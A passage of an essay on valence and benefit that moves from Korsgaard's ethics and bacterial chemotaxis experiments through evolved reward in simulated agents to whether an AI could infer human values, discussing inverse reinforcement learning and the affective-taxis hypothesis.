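Any theory that connects goodness with benefit has to say who benefits. Usually, what helps an animal's genes to spread also helps the animal, but the two can come apart. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half of its offspring. Suppose a variant cheats, so that 90 percent of a carrier's offspring inherit it, but also damages the carrier, which has eight offspring where others have ten. The numbers are illustrative, though biologists know of real genes that bias inheritance in this way. While the variant is rare,

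copies passed on by an ordinary gene = 10 × 0.5 = 5

copies passed on by the cheating variant = 8 × 0.9 = 7.2

The variant spreads by biasing inheritance, even though every animal that carries it is sicker and leaves fewer young. If function depends on the history of selection, biasing inheritance is the variant's function, and it performs it well. The animal's heart and lungs also have a function, which is to keep the animal alive, and the variant makes them worse at it. The history of selection produced both standards but doesn't rank them. Korsgaard can explain why the animal comes first. A gene has no point of view and nothing happens for its sake, so "good for the gene" just means that its copies become more common.

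A parasite is harder to dismiss as a rival to the host, because it too is a living thing that maintains itself. Suppose a single-celled parasite can breed only inside cats and weakens an infected rat's aversion to the smell of cats, as biologists think *Toxoplasma* does. The rat approaches a cat, which eats it.

| | What the event does for its functioning | What it means from its own point of view |
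|---|---|---|
| Parasite | Reaches a place where it can breed | Nothing, if it feels nothing |
| Rat | Dies | Bad |
| Cat | Gains a meal and an infection | Good, at least at first |

By the historical standard, the parasite's interference has succeeded when the rat's aversion has failed. If self-maintenance sets the standard, the rat, the parasite and the cat each have their own, and the biology doesn't determine which one to use. Counting only organisms that can feel rules out the parasite's standard. On Korsgaard's view, the parasite's success isn't a final good for anyone, which is a reason to ignore it when asking how the rat and the cat fare. This view doesn't decide between the rat and the cat, because both have a point of view.

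### From "good for" to "good"

In *Hedonism*, another chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argues that "good for me" is a confusion, because I can possess a thing but not its goodness. He concludes that if it is good that I have something, it is good absolutely, and everyone else has as much reason as I do to aim at my having it. This overlooks the possibility that "good for" names a relation, as "poisonous to" does. Chocolate can be poisonous to dogs without being poisonous absolutely. Moore is right, however, that the relation alone gives other people no reason to act. For example, the fact that a burglary is good for the burglar doesn't give his victims a reason to help him.

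Korsgaard reverses Moore's order. She thinks that everything good must be good for someone, and she calls value "tethered" for this reason. When people call something good absolutely, she says in a passage that Godfrey-Smith discusses in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021), they mean that it is good from everyone's point of view. Her route from a rat's food to that kind of goodness has roughly these steps:

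1. Food helps the rat to function, so it is functionally good for the rat.
2. The rat experiences its own condition as good or bad, so food is a final good for it.
3. When rational beings pursue what is good for them, they treat it as good absolutely.
4. They can claim this standing only because they are creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
5. The rat is such a creature too, so they must treat its good as absolutely good as well.

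Biology can establish that food helps the rat, and evidence about feeling could support the second step. The third step, which turns "good for" into "good", describes what people commit themselves to when they make choices, rather than organisms in general. It is easy to doubt, because a chess player can try hard to win without thinking that her victory is good from her opponent's point of view. Korsgaard's claim is more convincing when the stakes are high, because a person in agony rarely thinks that her pain matters only to her, although feeling that it matters to everyone doesn't prove that it does.

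In the fourth step, Korsgaard disagrees with Kant, whose ethics she otherwise follows. Kant thought that people have no duties to animals, because moral laws are laws that rational beings make for each other. Korsgaard answers that moral laws may protect other creatures even if only rational beings can make them. When she asks people to respect her interests, she is claiming protection as a creature that can suffer and flourish, and a rat is such a creature too. Someone who accepts her third step will find this hard to reject, since most of the goods people want others to respect, such as food, safety and freedom from pain, are also goods for animals.

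Even if we accept all five steps, we still don't know whether it is better for the rat to escape or for the cat to eat. A utilitarian would add up both animals' pleasures and pains in each case and compare the totals. Korsgaard rejects this because there is nobody for whom the total is good. She also denies that some creatures simply matter more than others, since there is no point of view from which to rank them. She thinks people can't treat all animals as human moral standards require, because nature doesn't conform to those standards. The rat's escape is good for the rat and bad for the cat, so calling it good without qualification requires a principle for weighing one animal against the other.

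## How well evolved attraction and aversion track benefit

Korsgaard's account of pleasure and Carruthers's account of valence both assume that evolved signals track benefit fairly closely. Biologists can test this assumption by comparing what attracts an organism with what helps it, and bacteria are the easiest organisms to start with.

### What attracts *E. coli* and what feeds it

In the 1960s the American biochemist Julius Adler asked whether *E. coli* detects its food directly or the energy it gets from the food. In the experiments described in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), excerpted in Lecuit's lecture slides *Cellular Motility*, he filled a thin glass tube with a solution of one chemical, put the tube among swimming bacteria for an hour and counted the cells that had gone inside. He also measured how fast the bacteria grew when that chemical was their only source of carbon and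 energy.

| Chemical | Hours for the population to double | Bacteria attracted in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1.2 | 187,000 |
| Gluconate | 1.1 | No response |
| Glycerol | 1.8 | No response |
| Succinate | 2.0 | 8,000 |
| Pyruvate | 3.0 | No response |

In Adler's experiments, *E. coli* grew slightly faster on gluconate than on glucose, yet gluconate did not attract the bacteria at all. They swam strongly toward serine but ignored pyruvate, although they consumed it readily. *E. coli* turns serine into pyruvate during digestion, so if the cells detected the products of digestion, pyruvate should have attracted them too. The chemicals that failed to attract the bacteria had not disabled them, since the cells still responded when Adler mixed in an attractant.

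Adler also found that mutants lacking the three enzymes needed to digest galactose still swam strongly toward it, and that ordinary cells swam toward chemicals that resemble attractants but are almost useless as food. He concluded that the receptors detect the attractants themselves. Unlike the simulated cells of Egbert and colleagues, whose metabolism steered them, such a cell cannot check whether the chemical it is following does it any good.

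However, this result is about the mechanism, and selection could still have given *E. coli* receptors for the chemicals that usually feed it. Later work suggests that it did. Yang, Pollard and colleagues (2015), in *Relation between chemotaxis and consumption of amino acids in bacteria*, measured how strongly the cell's signalling proteins responded to each of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. Seven of them acted as attractants at low concentrations. Aspartate, serine and cysteine were the strongest, producing half of the maximum response at concentrations below 10 micromolar.

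Yang and colleagues then grew the bacteria on an equal mixture of all 20 amino acids and recorded the order in which they disappeared. The cells consumed serine, cysteine and aspartate first. Of the seven strong attractants, the cells left only asparagine uneaten, and they ate it when they had no oxygen, as is common in the gut. Of the seven amino acids that the cells consumed efficiently, only glutamine did not attract them. According to Colin and colleagues, other studies have found the same pattern within a single class of chemicals. Some of these studies compared attraction with how soon the cells begin to grow on a chemical instead of the order of consumption.

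The signal tracks consumption well among amino acids, but much less well across all the chemicals a cell can live on. Consumption is also only a proxy for benefit. None of the 20 amino acids supported efficient growth as the sole carbon source, although several worked as a nitrogen source.

Yang and colleagues found that the amino acids leucine and valine, which *E. coli* avoids, slow its growth at a concentration of 1 millimolar. But serine and cysteine also slow its growth, and they are among its strongest attractants. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* reports that above about 0.1 millimolar, where serine and cysteine begin to slow growth, the cell stops adapting to them properly. It then swims with almost no tumbling and can hardly detect the gradient, so it no longer gathers where the concentration is highest. Selection may have favoured this flaw because it helps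 keep cells out of harmful concentrations. The review *Deciphering Bacterial Chemorepulsion* reports that *E. coli* swims toward another chemical, protocatechuic acid, at low concentrations and away from it at high ones, which inhibit growth.

### Attractants as signs of something else

In other bacteria the link between attraction and food is weaker still. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* responded to 18 of the 20 amino acids, but Yang and colleagues found no relation between the strength of its response and what it ate. They suggest that it uses amino acids, which plant roots and decaying matter release, as signs of a good place to be.

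In *The ecological roles of bacterial chemotaxis*, Keegstra, Carrara and Stocker (2022) extend this explanation to many cases in which bacteria swim toward chemicals that feed them poorly. They say an attractant can be a "means to an end". *Helicobacter pylori*, which infects the human stomach, swims toward bleach. White blood cells produce bleach to kill microbes, so its presence may be a sign of inflamed tissue that the bacterium can colonise. *B. subtilis* swims toward ethanol even at concentrations that slow its growth, perhaps because it preys on microbes that make ethanol.

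The same idea may explain why *E. coli* is so sensitive to serine and aspartate. When the cells already have glucose, digesting either amino acid increases their growth rate by only 10 to 20 percent. But when researchers spread a little of one of them evenly through soft agar that already contained plenty of food, the colony expanded twice as fast. Cells at the colony's edge consumed the amino acid, which created a gradient pointing outward. They followed it into empty territory before food ran short, leaving descendants to settle behind them, so much of the amino acid's benefit came from guiding the cells to new territory.

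This experiment shows how following serine can benefit a colony on a laboratory plate, but Keegstra and colleagues present that benefit only as a possible reason why the preference evolved. The results of Yang and colleagues can't show whether *E. coli* evolved to follow serine as food or to reach new territory, because it should consume serine early in either case. Even cells that follow serine to new territory have to consume it, since the gradient forms only when they remove serine from around them.

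Even swimming toward real food can leave a bacterium worse off. Keegstra and colleagues describe an experiment in which normal *E. coli* competed with a mutant that could not swim or follow gradients. In a well-mixed flask the mutant won, whatever the two strains were eating, because it put no resources into building flagella. When the researchers added a bead that slowly released amino acids, the swimmers won if the main food supported only slow growth, with a doubling time of more than about 70 minutes. On richer food the mutant still won, although only the swimmers could reach the bead. *E. coli* still makes flagella when it is growing fast, perhaps because building them takes about an hour and its food could soon run out, or because swimming has some benefit that the bead did not provide.

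### Responses that evolve in simulated agents

Biologists can measure a cell's current preferences but can rarely watch them evolve. In a simulation, they can watch preferences evolve and compare them exactly with benefit, because the programmer has decided what uses energy, what restores it and what kills. But because the programmer chose this standard of benefit, no simulation can show that it is the right one.

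Hesp, Heerebout and Phaf (2021), in *Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication*, describe an early simulation by den Dulk and colleagues (2003) in which small neural networks controlled agents that could meet food or predators. All the connections in the networks began at zero, so the agents at first moved without any order. Over the generations, organised approach and avoidance evolved, along with two routes from the senses to movement. A short route produced quick avoidance of almost anything. A longer one distinguished food from predators, and either changed the response to approach for food or strengthened the avoidance for predators. Den Dulk and colleagues based their work on the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's account of fear in the brain, which, like Papineau's vervet example, relies on the point that a false alarm does less harm than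 a missed threat.

In a later version by Hesp and colleagues, plants and predators gave off the same two scents in opposite proportions, 1 to 2 for plants and 2 to 1 for predators. An agent's fitness was its remaining energy at death multiplied by how long it had survived. Selection acted directly on the agents' responses, and their connections did not change during their lives. They therefore learned nothing and needed no reward or other signal that evaluated what they had done.

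When agents also learn, selection has to shape the evaluation that trains them, and it may do so badly. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited both a network for choosing actions and a way to evaluate situations and learn from them. The creatures became good at escaping carnivores from birth, but the evaluation that should have taught them to escape became badly adapted. *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, by Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, quotes Ackley and Littman's explanation. Since the creatures no longer needed to learn the skill, those with a poor evaluation did as well as those with a good one, so selection could not remove the fault. An evolved evaluation can therefore be wrong for a long time if something else protects the animal from its effects.

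Damoulas and colleagues tested when an inherited evaluation is worth having. Their agents had to keep one or two internal levels, such as energy, as high as possible. Each action raised or lowered a level by 0.1 or had no effect. In one design, the genes fixed the value of each action. In others, the genes fixed only the reward for a change in the agent's internal state, and each agent had to learn which actions brought that reward. With one level and an unchanging environment, all the designs produced perfect agents.

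The researchers then reversed the effects of the actions in every generation, so actions that had helped the parents harmed their offspring. Agents that inherited rewards for internal changes learned the new effects and did well. Those that inherited the value of each action failed, and their fitness dropped sharply even when the reversal came only once in 600 generations. How useful an evolved signal remains after a change therefore depends on what it responds to. The agents' needs stayed the same throughout, however, and if the healthy level had changed, the inherited rewards would have been wrong too.

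### Rewards that parents adjust

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) tested the effect of a harmful reward. His simulated animals, called Ents, learned from rewards for eating plants and mating. He also rewarded them for picking up coins, which were of no use to them. The reward was 0.3 for each coin and 1 for each offspring. Coins appeared every ten seconds. Ents that kept their originally learned behaviour could cope with up to 30 coins at a time, but 50 or more always wiped them out, because they spent so long collecting coins that they starved or failed to breed.

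Bailey then steadily increased the supply, starting from 10 coins at a time. Populations that continued to learn lasted about 50% longer than those that did not, but they also collapsed, because learning could only make them better at earning the same rewards. In other runs, each mother compared the reward she had gained from each source with an inherited expectation for her age. If she had gained more than expected from coins, she passed on a slightly higher reward for coins. If she had gained less, she passed on a slightly lower one. These populations survived more than 250 coins at a time, and the reward for coins fell toward zero.

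A mother who collected many coins passed on a stronger taste for them, even though collecting them had wasted her time. Selection corrected this, because keen collectors had fewer offspring. When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that supplied energy and made breeding more likely, the reward for collecting them rose to its maximum of 1, in about 8,000 seconds for weak vitamins and 4,000 for strong ones. When he made the coins poisonous, the reward fell almost to zero.

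Bailey's experiment is good evidence that rewards can come to track benefit without anyone specifying the result. It is weaker evidence about natural selection, because the mothers passed on what they had experienced, whereas genes change by mutation. Bailey also chose the starting rewards by trial and error and kept the penalty for pain fixed, so the experiment does not show how an aversion to injury could begin.

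When he let the Ents' bodies evolve as well, a fast increase in coins destroyed the population. When coins increased more slowly, the Ents became smaller and shorter-lived, with the average maximum lifespan falling from 200 seconds to 118. They also became very numerous and eventually picked up nearly every coin without dying out. They survived this mismatch between reward and benefit partly because their bodies had evolved to suit collecting coins, which was useless to them.

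### Fear of predators

The most direct test of whether aversion follows danger is Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*. They simulated up to 450 prey and 50 predators in a walled square. Prey gained one unit of energy from each item of food and needed roughly 20 to 30 units to reproduce. A predator that touched a prey animal with its mouth ate it. Every newborn started with a random neural network and had to learn how to move from nothing, so it inherited no behaviour. What it did inherit was a set of four weights, which determined its reward at each moment:

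reward = w_eat × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (effort) + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of the nearest prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of the nearest predator)

Effort and closeness both range from 0 to 1, and closeness counts only for animals within the forward field of view. The weights began near zero and changed by mutation. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative w_pred "fear". Suppose a prey animal has a w_pred of −20 and sees a predator at a closeness of 0.5. It receives a reward of 0.1 × (−20) × 0.5 = −1 at every step until the predator is further away or out of view. If its w_pred were +20, the reward would be +1 at every step.

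The formula contains no penalty for losing energy or dying. This reflects a real difficulty, since an animal can't learn from being killed. A prey animal whose weight w_pred is zero would have hardly any reason to learn to avoid predators, whereas one with a negative weight gets a warning while still alive. The warning is crude, because the prey can stop it by turning until the predator is out of sight, but turning away is also how an animal that moves forward begins to escape. "Fear" here is a name for a negative number, so the design gives no evidence about whether such an animal would feel afraid.

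Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, each for about 10 million steps, or nearly 500 generations of prey. Fear of predators predominated in three runs. In the other two, most prey had evolved a positive weight for predators, so that seeing one was rewarding. These prey also had strongly positive weights for each other, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had reduced each animal's need to avoid predators on its own.

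Every run contained some prey of both kinds. In the run that Kanagawa and Doya analysed most closely, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. Members of one were mostly attracted to predators and stayed in larger groups, while members of the other were more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The lineages coexisted for millions of steps before the solitary one became more numerous. This supports the idea that grouping is a defence, but it doesn't explain why attraction to predators would be useful. Prey with a weight of zero, neither attracted to predators nor averse to them, would have grouped just as closely. The attraction may be a fault that persisted because grouping protected the prey, just as skilled escape protected Ackley and Littman's creatures despite their faulty evaluations.

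Fear grew stronger when predators became more dangerous. When predators had wider mouths, which made hunting easier, prey evolved more negative weights for predators and more positive ones for each other. But fear did not always increase with the number of predators. When food was more plentiful, the average predator population rose from about 23 to 25, yet most prey had a positive weight for predators. This second result is less secure, because predators or prey died out in many of the runs with plentiful food, so Kanagawa and Doya could use only 5 of the 13. Runs in which both species survived may not be typical.

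Predators with wide mouths tended to evolve a negative weight for eating, although they could not live without it. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this kept them from eating all their prey. In a run they excluded, predators with a strong taste for eating died out soon after the prey population crashed. Restraint would help the predators as a group, but a greedier individual should usually do better than its neighbours, so it isn't obvious how selection would maintain restraint. There were also only about 22 predators at a time, and chance alone can change an inherited trait a good deal in a population that small.

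### Attraction to pitfalls

Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with pitfalls, which stayed in one place and took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched one, a third to a half of what an agent needs to reproduce. They expected the agents might evolve something like fear of these places. The population died out in two of seven runs. In the other five, the weight for pitfalls became positive, which means the agents had evolved to find the sight of a pitfall rewarding.

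The likely reason is that food accumulated near pitfalls, while food in safe places soon disappeared. Pitfalls therefore became a sign of where food was most plentiful. A good forager could also survive the damage. Some agents collided with pitfalls three or four times and lived, but many others died close to them.

A simplified calculation shows why the risk could be worth taking. Suppose that a trip to the edge of a pitfall yields three items of food and a trip elsewhere yields one, and let p be the chance of falling in. The numbers are illustrative. The dangerous trip brings more energy on average if

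3 − 10p > 1,

which is true whenever p is less than 0.2. If a fall killed the agent instead, and the rest of its life was worth 100 units, the trip would pay only if p was less than 0.02. The same amount of food can therefore justify approaching a hazard that injures and not one that kills.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear evolved toward predators because predators hunt, kill and increase in number. Their comparison can't separate these causes, since the pitfalls lacked all three and also changed where the food was. Even a stationary pitfall might well have produced fear if it killed on contact or had no food around it. The evidence that food collected near the pitfalls comes from a picture and a map of deaths from a single run. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the food. The five results also exclude the weights of the two populations that died out,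 which may have liked pitfalls too much.

### A reflex that got in the way

Sometimes a designer, rather than selection, supplies the aversion. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) simulated pairs of small wheeled robots that had to find a feeding zone in a one-metre-square arena. A robot could detect the zone only by driving over it, but it could send its partner a one-bit signal. A pair's fitness was the average share of a minute that its two robots spent in the feeding zone.

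In some robots, an evolving neural network alone controlled behaviour. In others, the network competed with built-in reflexes for exploring and for avoiding obstacles. The robots with a network alone did best, even though the reflexes dealt with basic problems and left the network free to learn the rest. They spent about 59 percent of their time on the food, compared with 36 percent for robots whose reflex strengths could evolve along with the network and 26 percent for robots whose reflex strengths were fixed.

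The avoidance reflex treated the other robot as an obstacle. This made sense for a robot working alone, but here both robots needed to be in the same small circle. Montes-Gonzalez had set the link between detecting an obstacle and avoiding it at 0.9, and over 150 generations it fell to 0.79, 0.53 and 0.61 in the three runs. He interprets this as selection weakening an innate response that no longer suited the task.

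That interpretation needs some caution, because the three settings that Montes-Gonzalez reports as changing in the same direction in every run could have done so by chance. The robots had 17 such settings, and if each had drifted up or down at random, about four would have changed in the same direction every time. Avoidance was also not the main problem for the robots with fixed reflexes, as it came before only 5 of the 46 occasions on which one of them left the food. The reflexes seem to have done most of their harm by taking control while the robots were away from the food and disrupting the search. The gap in performance is better evidence that the reflexes were a hindrance than the change in any one setting.

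### Three kinds of mismatch

In some of the cases above, nothing has gone wrong even though the organism approaches something harmful, and the other cases differ in what has gone wrong.

One kind of mismatch arises when an organism responds to a cue for a benefit rather than to the benefit itself. Bleach is bad for *Helicobacter*, but the bacterium gains from swimming toward it if doing so usually leads to inflamed tissue. The response fails when the cue occurs without what it normally indicates, as when an experimenter adds bleach to a dish. Selection won't necessarily remove the response, because it may still help more often than it harms.

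When the environment changes, by contrast, a response that used to help now usually does harm. Damoulas and colleagues' agents with inherited action values were in this position after each reversal. Bailey's Ents and the robots were in a similar position, although a designer had given the Ents their reward and the robots their reflex. The Ents' taste for coins did little harm while coins were scarce, and avoiding obstacles is useful for a robot with no partner. In a changed environment, selection does tend to correct the signal if the population lasts long enough.

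The attraction to pitfalls regularly harms the agents, and they would be better off if the food lay somewhere else. But given where the food is, agents that went near the pitfalls seem to have done better on average than those that stayed away.

Whether any of these is an error depends on what the signal means. The table applies the main theories to one example of each kind. It uses Carruthers's version of evaluativism, in which valence represents adaptive value, and assumes for comparison that simple signals can have valence.

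| | Neander | Papineau and Millikan | Evaluativism | Imperativism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium follows a cue when the thing it usually indicates is absent | True | False | False | Neither |
| An animal is attracted to something that helped its ancestors but now harms it | True | False | False | Neither |
| An agent approaches a pitfall, is hurt, and gains more in food than it loses | True | True | True | Neither |

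Neander counts all three signals as true because each occurs in response to what the system was selected to detect. For Papineau and Millikan, the first two are false, and the third is true because there was food by the pitfall. Evaluativism gives the same answers for a different reason, which is that only the pitfall was worth approaching on balance. Imperativists treat the signals as commands, which can't be false, so they find no errors.

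None of the theories distinguishes a misleading cue from a changed environment. The two differ in how often the signal fails, but frequent failure need not change what a signal means, as Papineau's vervets show, since nearly all their eagle calls are false alarms. The vervets also complicate the idea of accepting some harm for a greater benefit. Like the quick avoidance in den Dulk and colleagues' agents, each needless alarm is false, yet giving alarms so readily does more good than harm. By contrast, an agent hurt at a pitfall where it found food was harmed even though its signal was true.

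On Papineau's formula, the research on bacteria also affects what *E. coli*'s signal means. A fall in phosphorylated CheY means "more food this way" if longer runs spread because they brought cells to food. If cells that followed serine left more descendants mainly by reaching empty territory, the signal serine triggers means something closer to "open ground this way". If both benefits mattered, it may have to mean "food or open ground this way". Neander's reading, "more attractant this way", stays the same whatever biologists discover about the advantage.

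Whether the attraction was beneficial also depends on whose benefit counts. Selection favours a weight if agents with it leave more descendants on average, even if it shortens some of their lives. By that standard the attraction was a success, even for an agent that bred several times and then died in a pitfall. If the standard is staying alive, the same agent was attracted to something bad for it.

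## Whether an AI could learn human values from such signals

Kanagawa and Doya could find out what attracted their simulated animals by looking up four numbers, but a person's values can't be looked up this way. This makes AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals, more difficult. Some alignment researchers have therefore become interested in evolved approach and avoidance. If human evaluation grew out of a simple mechanism, an AI might learn what people value by modelling that mechanism instead of guessing from what they do.

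### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

The usual way to guess what people value is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain their behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The inverse method works if people always choose the best way to get what they want, but they forget things, put things off and act on false beliefs.

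Suppose a man shakes white powder from an unlabelled jar over his porridge. He may want sugar and believe the jar contains sugar, or want salt and believe it contains salt. Both combinations of belief and value produce the same act. If the jar contains salt, an AI that assumes he knows this will conclude that he likes salty porridge, even if he wanted sugar.

Watching him take a spoonful could settle this case. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching can remove a deeper ambiguity. They imagine an AI that can predict exactly what a person would do in every situation. The AI tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's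 reasoning, biases and mistakes, including those that come from false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Take someone who always eats cake when it is offered. At least three accounts fit:

| Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | Planner | Result |
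|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Eats |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Eats |
| 0 | 0 | Eats whatever the rewards are | Eats |

The first person likes cake, the second hates it but always does the opposite of what they want, and the third doesn't care. An AI that gave them all cake would please the first person but give the second something they hate.

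Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the second account is almost as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs. A realistic account, in which the person loves cake, also wants to be healthy and has weak self-control, is probably longer than any of the three. Preferring simpler accounts would therefore favour those three over the realistic one. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one.

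Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", but the comparison is loose, because whether someone likes cake is a fact about that person, even if behaviour can't settle it. Their theorem concerns only behaviour, so it leaves open whether evidence from inside the body or brain could help.

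### The affective-taxis hypothesis

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, look for evidence of human values in the body. They point out that a racing heart can feel like romantic attraction or the strain of exercise, depending on what the person believes caused it. They also think the common alternatives to inferring a reward function avoid the problem. An AI that copies human behaviour tends to fail in unfamiliar situations. Training on human ratings puts raters in place of the reward function without explaining what the raters value, and people's reports of their preferences are unreliable. Sennesh and Ramstead propose that an aligned AI should model how people's feelings arise and which bodily conditions those feelings respond to.

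Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that valence first served to connect an animal's internal condition with its movement through space. Single cells already steered by taxis, and the first animals to do so with a brain were probably early bilaterians, the ancestors of worms, insects and vertebrates, which had a left and a right side. In the ancestors of vertebrates, the sheet of tissue that forms the nervous system began to fold into a tube inside the body. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that, because of this change, the steering system came to guide the animal through a space whose dimensions are bodily conditions, such as temperature and energy, as well as through its surroundings. A cold, hungry animal is at one point in this space, and eating or finding shelter moves it to another. The systems that learn to predict reward would have evolved later, to speed this movement up or slow it down.

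The formula for reward comes from taxis in ordinary space:

r(t) = d/dt log γ(z(t)) = |∇ log γ| × speed × cos θ

Here z(t) is the animal's position, γ is the density of attractants there, and θ is the angle between the direction of movement and the direction in which log γ rises fastest. Reward is positive when the animal moves up the gradient, negative when it moves down and zero when it moves sideways or stays still. The animal's needs determine each attractant's weight in γ, so food counts for less after a meal.

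Because of the logarithm, the total reward depends only on the proportional change in density. If the density rises from 1 to 2, the total reward is log 2 − log 1 = 0.69. A rise from 10 to 20 also gives 0.69, while a rise from 10 to 11 gives only 0.10. Biologists call this kind of response fold-change detection.

Multiplying the density by ten everywhere would therefore leave every reward unchanged. An animal with this signal can't tell from it how well off it is, just as the bacterium tumbles at the same rate in rich and thin broth. If the landscape stays fixed, the total reward for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends. An animal that climbs from a density of 1 to 20 and returns gains 3.0 and then loses 3.0. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward has the same property unless the animal discounts later rewards.

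The two forms of the equation also agree only while the animal's needs stay the same. If an animal sits beside its food and gets hungrier, the food's weight in γ rises, so the first form gives a positive reward. The second form gives none, because the animal's speed is zero. The difference matters little for an animal crossing a dish, but a theory of bodily needs has to specify which form it uses.

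### What the worm can and cannot show

In most vertebrates, learning makes the landscape hard to infer from behaviour, because the animal acts on predictions about what will happen later. Sennesh and Ramstead therefore choose the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists have sequenced its genome and mapped the connections between its neurons, and its movements toward and away from chemicals follow a few standard patterns. According to Sennesh and Ramstead, it can learn to link cues from different senses but doesn't link them over time. Its behaviour would then depend on the present stimulus, and researchers wouldn't have to separate out the effects of beliefs about the future.

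They ran no experiment of their own, and the parts of the proposal differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them:

| Part of the proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some sensory neurons in the worm respond to proportional change | Experiments by others support this |
| Activating the worm's dopamine neurons slows it, as if it were feeding in a patch | Measured by others |
| Serotonin shifts the worm from seeking food to using it | Suggestion; experiments on serotonin point in different directions |
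| Neurons that monitor the body also respond to proportional change | Prediction |
| Human valence is movement through a landscape of bodily states | Hypothesis |

They also describe a simulated worm that would receive the reward in the formula, and propose comparing it with agents trained in other ways, including homeostatic learning. They accept that the worm's responses are much simpler than a human's. A model of people would need many more dimensions than temperature and metabolism, and would have to include learning over time, concepts and the ability to think about other minds.

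The worm makes the inverse problem easier. On Sennesh and Ramstead's account, it climbs the gradient with some random wandering, and over a long enough period it spends time in each place in proportion to the density there. A spot where it spends twice as long as in another is twice as attractive. An observer could in principle work out from the worm's track how attractive each place is, though Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that it is still hard to find a unique answer with current methods of this kind.

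Armstrong and Mindermann's second cake-eater has a parallel in the worm. Suppose γ is replaced with 1/γ, which turns every hill into a valley, and the worm always moves down the gradient. Since log(1/γ) = −log γ, its track is exactly the same. To rule out this interpretation, the observer has to assume that worms approach what they value. That seems harmless for a worm, because it is hard to see what else "value" could mean for it. But many smokers approach cigarettes every day while wishing they didn't, and an AI that made the same assumption about them would infer that they value cigarettes and buy them more.

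Evidence about bodily states might help with the smoker, but it would have to include more than nicotine levels. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that a landscape of changing bodily needs can capture even the desire to keep a promise. They don't show how with a worked example, and it would be hard to do, because someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend may end up tired, poorer and no closer to any bodily set point. They may be right that an aligned AI must represent people's feelings, but that is not enough, since a skilled con artist also represents them.

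### What would satisfy a bacterium

*The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*, a thought experiment posted online, illustrates the problem. The reader views four or five *E. coli* cells under a microscope and tries to satisfy their values. The reader stands in for a powerful AI, and the cells stand in for humanity. Anyone with a general method for aligning an AI should be able to try it on the cells.

Serving the cell's signal would mean making it continue to indicate that conditions were improving. The experiment in which glutamate rose everywhere at once did this for a while. But if the cell responds only to proportional change, the researcher has to keep doubling the concentration. If they started with 1 micromolar of serine and doubled it every minute, they would pass 0.1 millimolar, where serine begins to slow the cell's growth, within seven minutes. The signal would stop matching the cell's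 welfare long before the concentration reached about 1 molar, after twenty minutes.

An AI trying to help an *E. coli* cell survive might freeze it. Laboratories keep *E. coli* alive for years this way, but the frozen cells do not swim, eat or divide. To help the cell reproduce, the AI might instead put it in a well-stirred flask of rich broth. Mutants that can't swim outgrow normal cells in such a flask, so after enough generations the descendants might have lost the behaviour that made the cell seem to want anything.

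*The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* rejects reproduction as the goal the AI should serve, because it is evolution's goal and not the cell's. The paper argues that the AI should instead serve the "frozen-in" approximation to fitness that evolution left in the cell, even in new environments. People would want the same treatment, it argues, since few of them want an AI to maximise the number of their descendants. This is right about people, but it doesn't show how to find a cell's frozen-in values. If those values are whatever the receptors respond to, the AI should keep adding serine.

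One commenter suggests listing the effects of each of the cell's few thousand proteins, keeping the effects that many proteins produce, and treating those with many causes and few further effects as the cell's final goals. Carbon dioxide would be a strong candidate by that test, because many of the cell's reactions release it and it then drifts away. Another commenter would keep the cells fed and alive, which is a sensible precaution. A third says that the question has no answer, since bacteria have no values. This third answer seems the best one for *E. coli*, because nothing in the cell makes its signal, its survival or its reproduction something that it wants.

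Another commenter accepts that the test is hard but denies that it shows much about people. Humans can compare slightly wiser versions of themselves and say which they would trust. Those versions could then choose still wiser ones, and so on. The process might run out of obvious improvements or reach a crazy result, but people, unlike bacteria, can at least start it.

This is the most important difference between the two cases, because it gives the AI evidence beyond approach and avoidance. The smoker can say that the version of himself who has stopped smoking is the one to listen to. Critics in the same discussion reply that people often invent explanations for their choices afterwards, and that anyone who can't work out the values of a single cell can't yet tell whether a chain of wiser selves would end up anywhere good. One participant points out that unreliable answers can still be informative.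 The second worry is more serious, because a member of a raiding party might choose, as his wiser self, a man who raids more cleverly. The process can begin once he says whom he trusts, but that doesn't guarantee it will correct the values he started with.

### Building values out of valence

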